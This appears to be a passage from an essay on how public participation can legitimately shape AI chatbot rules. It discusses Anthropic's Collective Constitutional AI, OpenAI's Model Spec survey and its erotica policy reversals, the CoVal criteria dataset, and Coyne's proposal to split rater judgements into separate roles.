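In an ordinary legislature, people who lose one vote may win the next, and Coyne thinks this helps explain why they should accept majority rule. This defence works only if the same people don't always lose. A developer needs to give a permanent minority stronger protection, such as extra weight, a veto or a right that no vote can override.

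#### Does a chatbot need a mandate?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that most decisions about AI don't need the kind of legitimacy that laws need. He also argues that wider participation overlaps with existing institutions, takes time that disadvantaged people can least spare, and can overlook injustices that the public doesn't notice. He would rather make the agencies that regulate AI more democratic.

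His first point seems right for most products. Few people think a publisher needs a public vote on its advice columns, since readers can buy another book. The point is weaker for a chatbot that talks to a large part of the population, especially if its few competitors have similar rules. His proposal also provides more accountability than a panel of raters, because a regulator can order a company to change its policy and a court can review the order. But a regulator can't rule on every kind of reply, so a company still needs another way to decide most of them.

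### A constitution written by the public

Collective Constitutional AI was an attempt to give the public some of this authority. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, replaces many human ratings with a language model that compares answers according to written principles, the "constitution". Anthropic's employees had compiled the original list. In 2023, the company and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write another. Huang and colleagues describe these steps:

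1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily in race, which its tools couldn't track. Only people with some familiarity with generative AI could take part, because pilots without this filter had produced nonsense.
2. On Polis, an online platform for this kind of consultation, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
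3. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for consensus across the groups.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

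The consensus score protects minorities better than a simple majority does. It multiplies the shares of each group that agree:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants. If 95% of group A and 20% of group B support a statement, it has 80% support overall, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

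This protects only minorities that the software detects. If people who have been through a crisis make up 5% of each of two groups and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and is easily accepted.

#### What the public wanted

Participants agreed on most things, and the median statement scored 0.70. By the researchers' count, about half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

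The two groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual rights. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists one rejected statement favouring the common good and another favouring personal responsibility and liberty. Leaving both out is fair to each group but gives the model no guidance on the question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between principles were left to the model. The procedure was designed to find points on which people already agreed, although fair procedures are most useful where people disagree.

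#### What changed

The researchers then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was particularly large for disability. Both models answered opinion surveys slightly more like liberals than like conservatives.

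Human raters barely noticed a difference between the models. Huang and colleagues report that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. A gap that size means winning about 53% of comparisons. The gap was only just statistically significant, and they label the same scores "harmfulness" elsewhere, so it is weak evidence for either constitution. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution.

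The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

Anthropic had not promised to adopt the result, so Coyne's second condition for authority was not met. The organisers also made many of the decisions that shaped the result, and they were unusually open about this in their accounts. They limited the public constitution to 95 ideas because Anthropic's had 95. Moderators removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model had no way to do so. They would probably also have removed a statement that a chatbot should call for help when a user is suicidal, although a company might want a mandate on that sort of question.

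### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Three answers reflected different opinions about the ideal reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the four answers, gave their reasons, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, to see where the two rankings differed.

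People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If they had split 80–20 on every pair of answers, no ranking could have matched them more than 80% of the time. OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, so that training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain some of its agreement with people.

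OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved the match with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Maya's remark about her friends is such a sign. The automated method scales to more participants, but in this single example it was worse at identifying what they cared about in a case like hers.

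#### Who decided

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news site's summary, reports that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that participants supported, which would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. There are decent reasons for caution about both, since participants judged one answer at a time and, as OpenAI notes, weren't asked to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence, or to consider the effects of political persuasion on a large scale.

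What happened later to the erotica proposal is a good test of who was in charge. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He told critics that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2025). By March 2026, OpenAI was backing away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes the retreat to a new focus on business customers and reports technical problems, including difficulty removing references to incest and bestiality.

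OpenAI may have been right each time, but nobody had surveyed the public again between the refusal, the announcement and the retreat. Product plans and technical problems influenced the outcome more than the participants' preference did. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about opinion, and OpenAI kept the authority. That arrangement is reasonable if a company describes it accurately. Coyne worries that a company could advertise public input and so appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping nearly all the control. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its project.

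#### What the participants' criteria can predict

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, presents the criteria that participants rated and wrote for 986 of the prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often favours the dominant views among participants.

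They tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, about 300 of whom were new to the study. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order.

We would expect this gap if people want different things, since an average is easier to predict than one person's judgement. The scores could help a developer choose a default reply that a crowd would approve of, but they are only a modest guide to what one person, such as Maya, wants, and the people who supplied them were judging replies to someone else.

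### Whose interests are the models supposed to serve?

A company can write a model's rules and still require the model to serve somebody else, just as a hospital's guidelines can require doctors to act for their patients. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions over users'. A few hard rules apply regardless of instructions, but most of the others are defaults that users and developers can change.

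OpenAI says its goal as a company is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. For example, it wants a model to write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user asks, without first demanding an ethical justification, even though the product will harm people outside the conversation.

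OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The qualification about time is sensible, because an hour with a chatbot may do Maya good. But somebody has to judge which hours are beneficial, and thumbs-up ratings were a poor guide in the GPT-4o episode.

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also distinguishes between the company, businesses that build on the model, and users, and normally gives them different degrees of trust. Claude is supposed to help people on their own terms, while giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is close to an informed-preference standard and has the same difficulty, because Claude has to predict what somebody like Maya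 would endorse in a calmer state.

The companies make the final decisions about both documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes. This is mostly extension, with outsiders providing evidence.

Defaults that users can change do give some authority to the person affected, though. If Maya tells the chatbot that she wants blunt answers, her instruction counts because it is her conversation, whether or not a representative sample would have chosen the same. A sample can't have that kind of standing over her. Her authority is least appropriate in an emergency, when she may be least able to judge what she needs.

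### Splitting the question

Coyne's main recommendation is to stop collecting a single judgement of quality. Developers should divide it into parts, and recruit, instruct and check raters separately for each. A single score for the reply to Maya would merge at least four questions:

| Part of the question | Suitable role | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tone too formal? | Extension, with some evidence about what users like | The company may decide on its own style |
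| Does asking about suicide make her safer? | Evidence about a fact | It has an answer, and some people know more about it than others |
| Would people find the question intrusive? | Evidence about community opinion | What counts as intrusive depends on what people think |
| May the chatbot alert someone against her wishes? | Authority | Informed people disagree, and the decision affects the public |

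The division requires a developer to use several groups of raters instead of one, and its boundaries are not always clear. For example, whether a question is intrusive affects whether the person asked will answer it honestly, which in turn affects her safety. Coyne's choice of roles also depends on contestable views about which questions have answers. Someone who thinks there is a fact about when it is right to break a confidence would look for moral experts on that question instead of holding a vote.

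The separate judgements also have to be combined, because the chatbot sends only one reply. Suppose counsellors judge that asking about suicide makes users safer, but 60% of a representative sample would rather a chatbot didn't ask. Someone has to decide how much weight each judgement gets, and Coyne suggests that this is itself a question for one of the three roles. The public may put avoiding embarrassment ahead of safety, while counsellors would have to decide how much privacy matters, which their training doesn't qualify them to do. At present, the employees who write the Model Spec and Claude's constitution set the weights.
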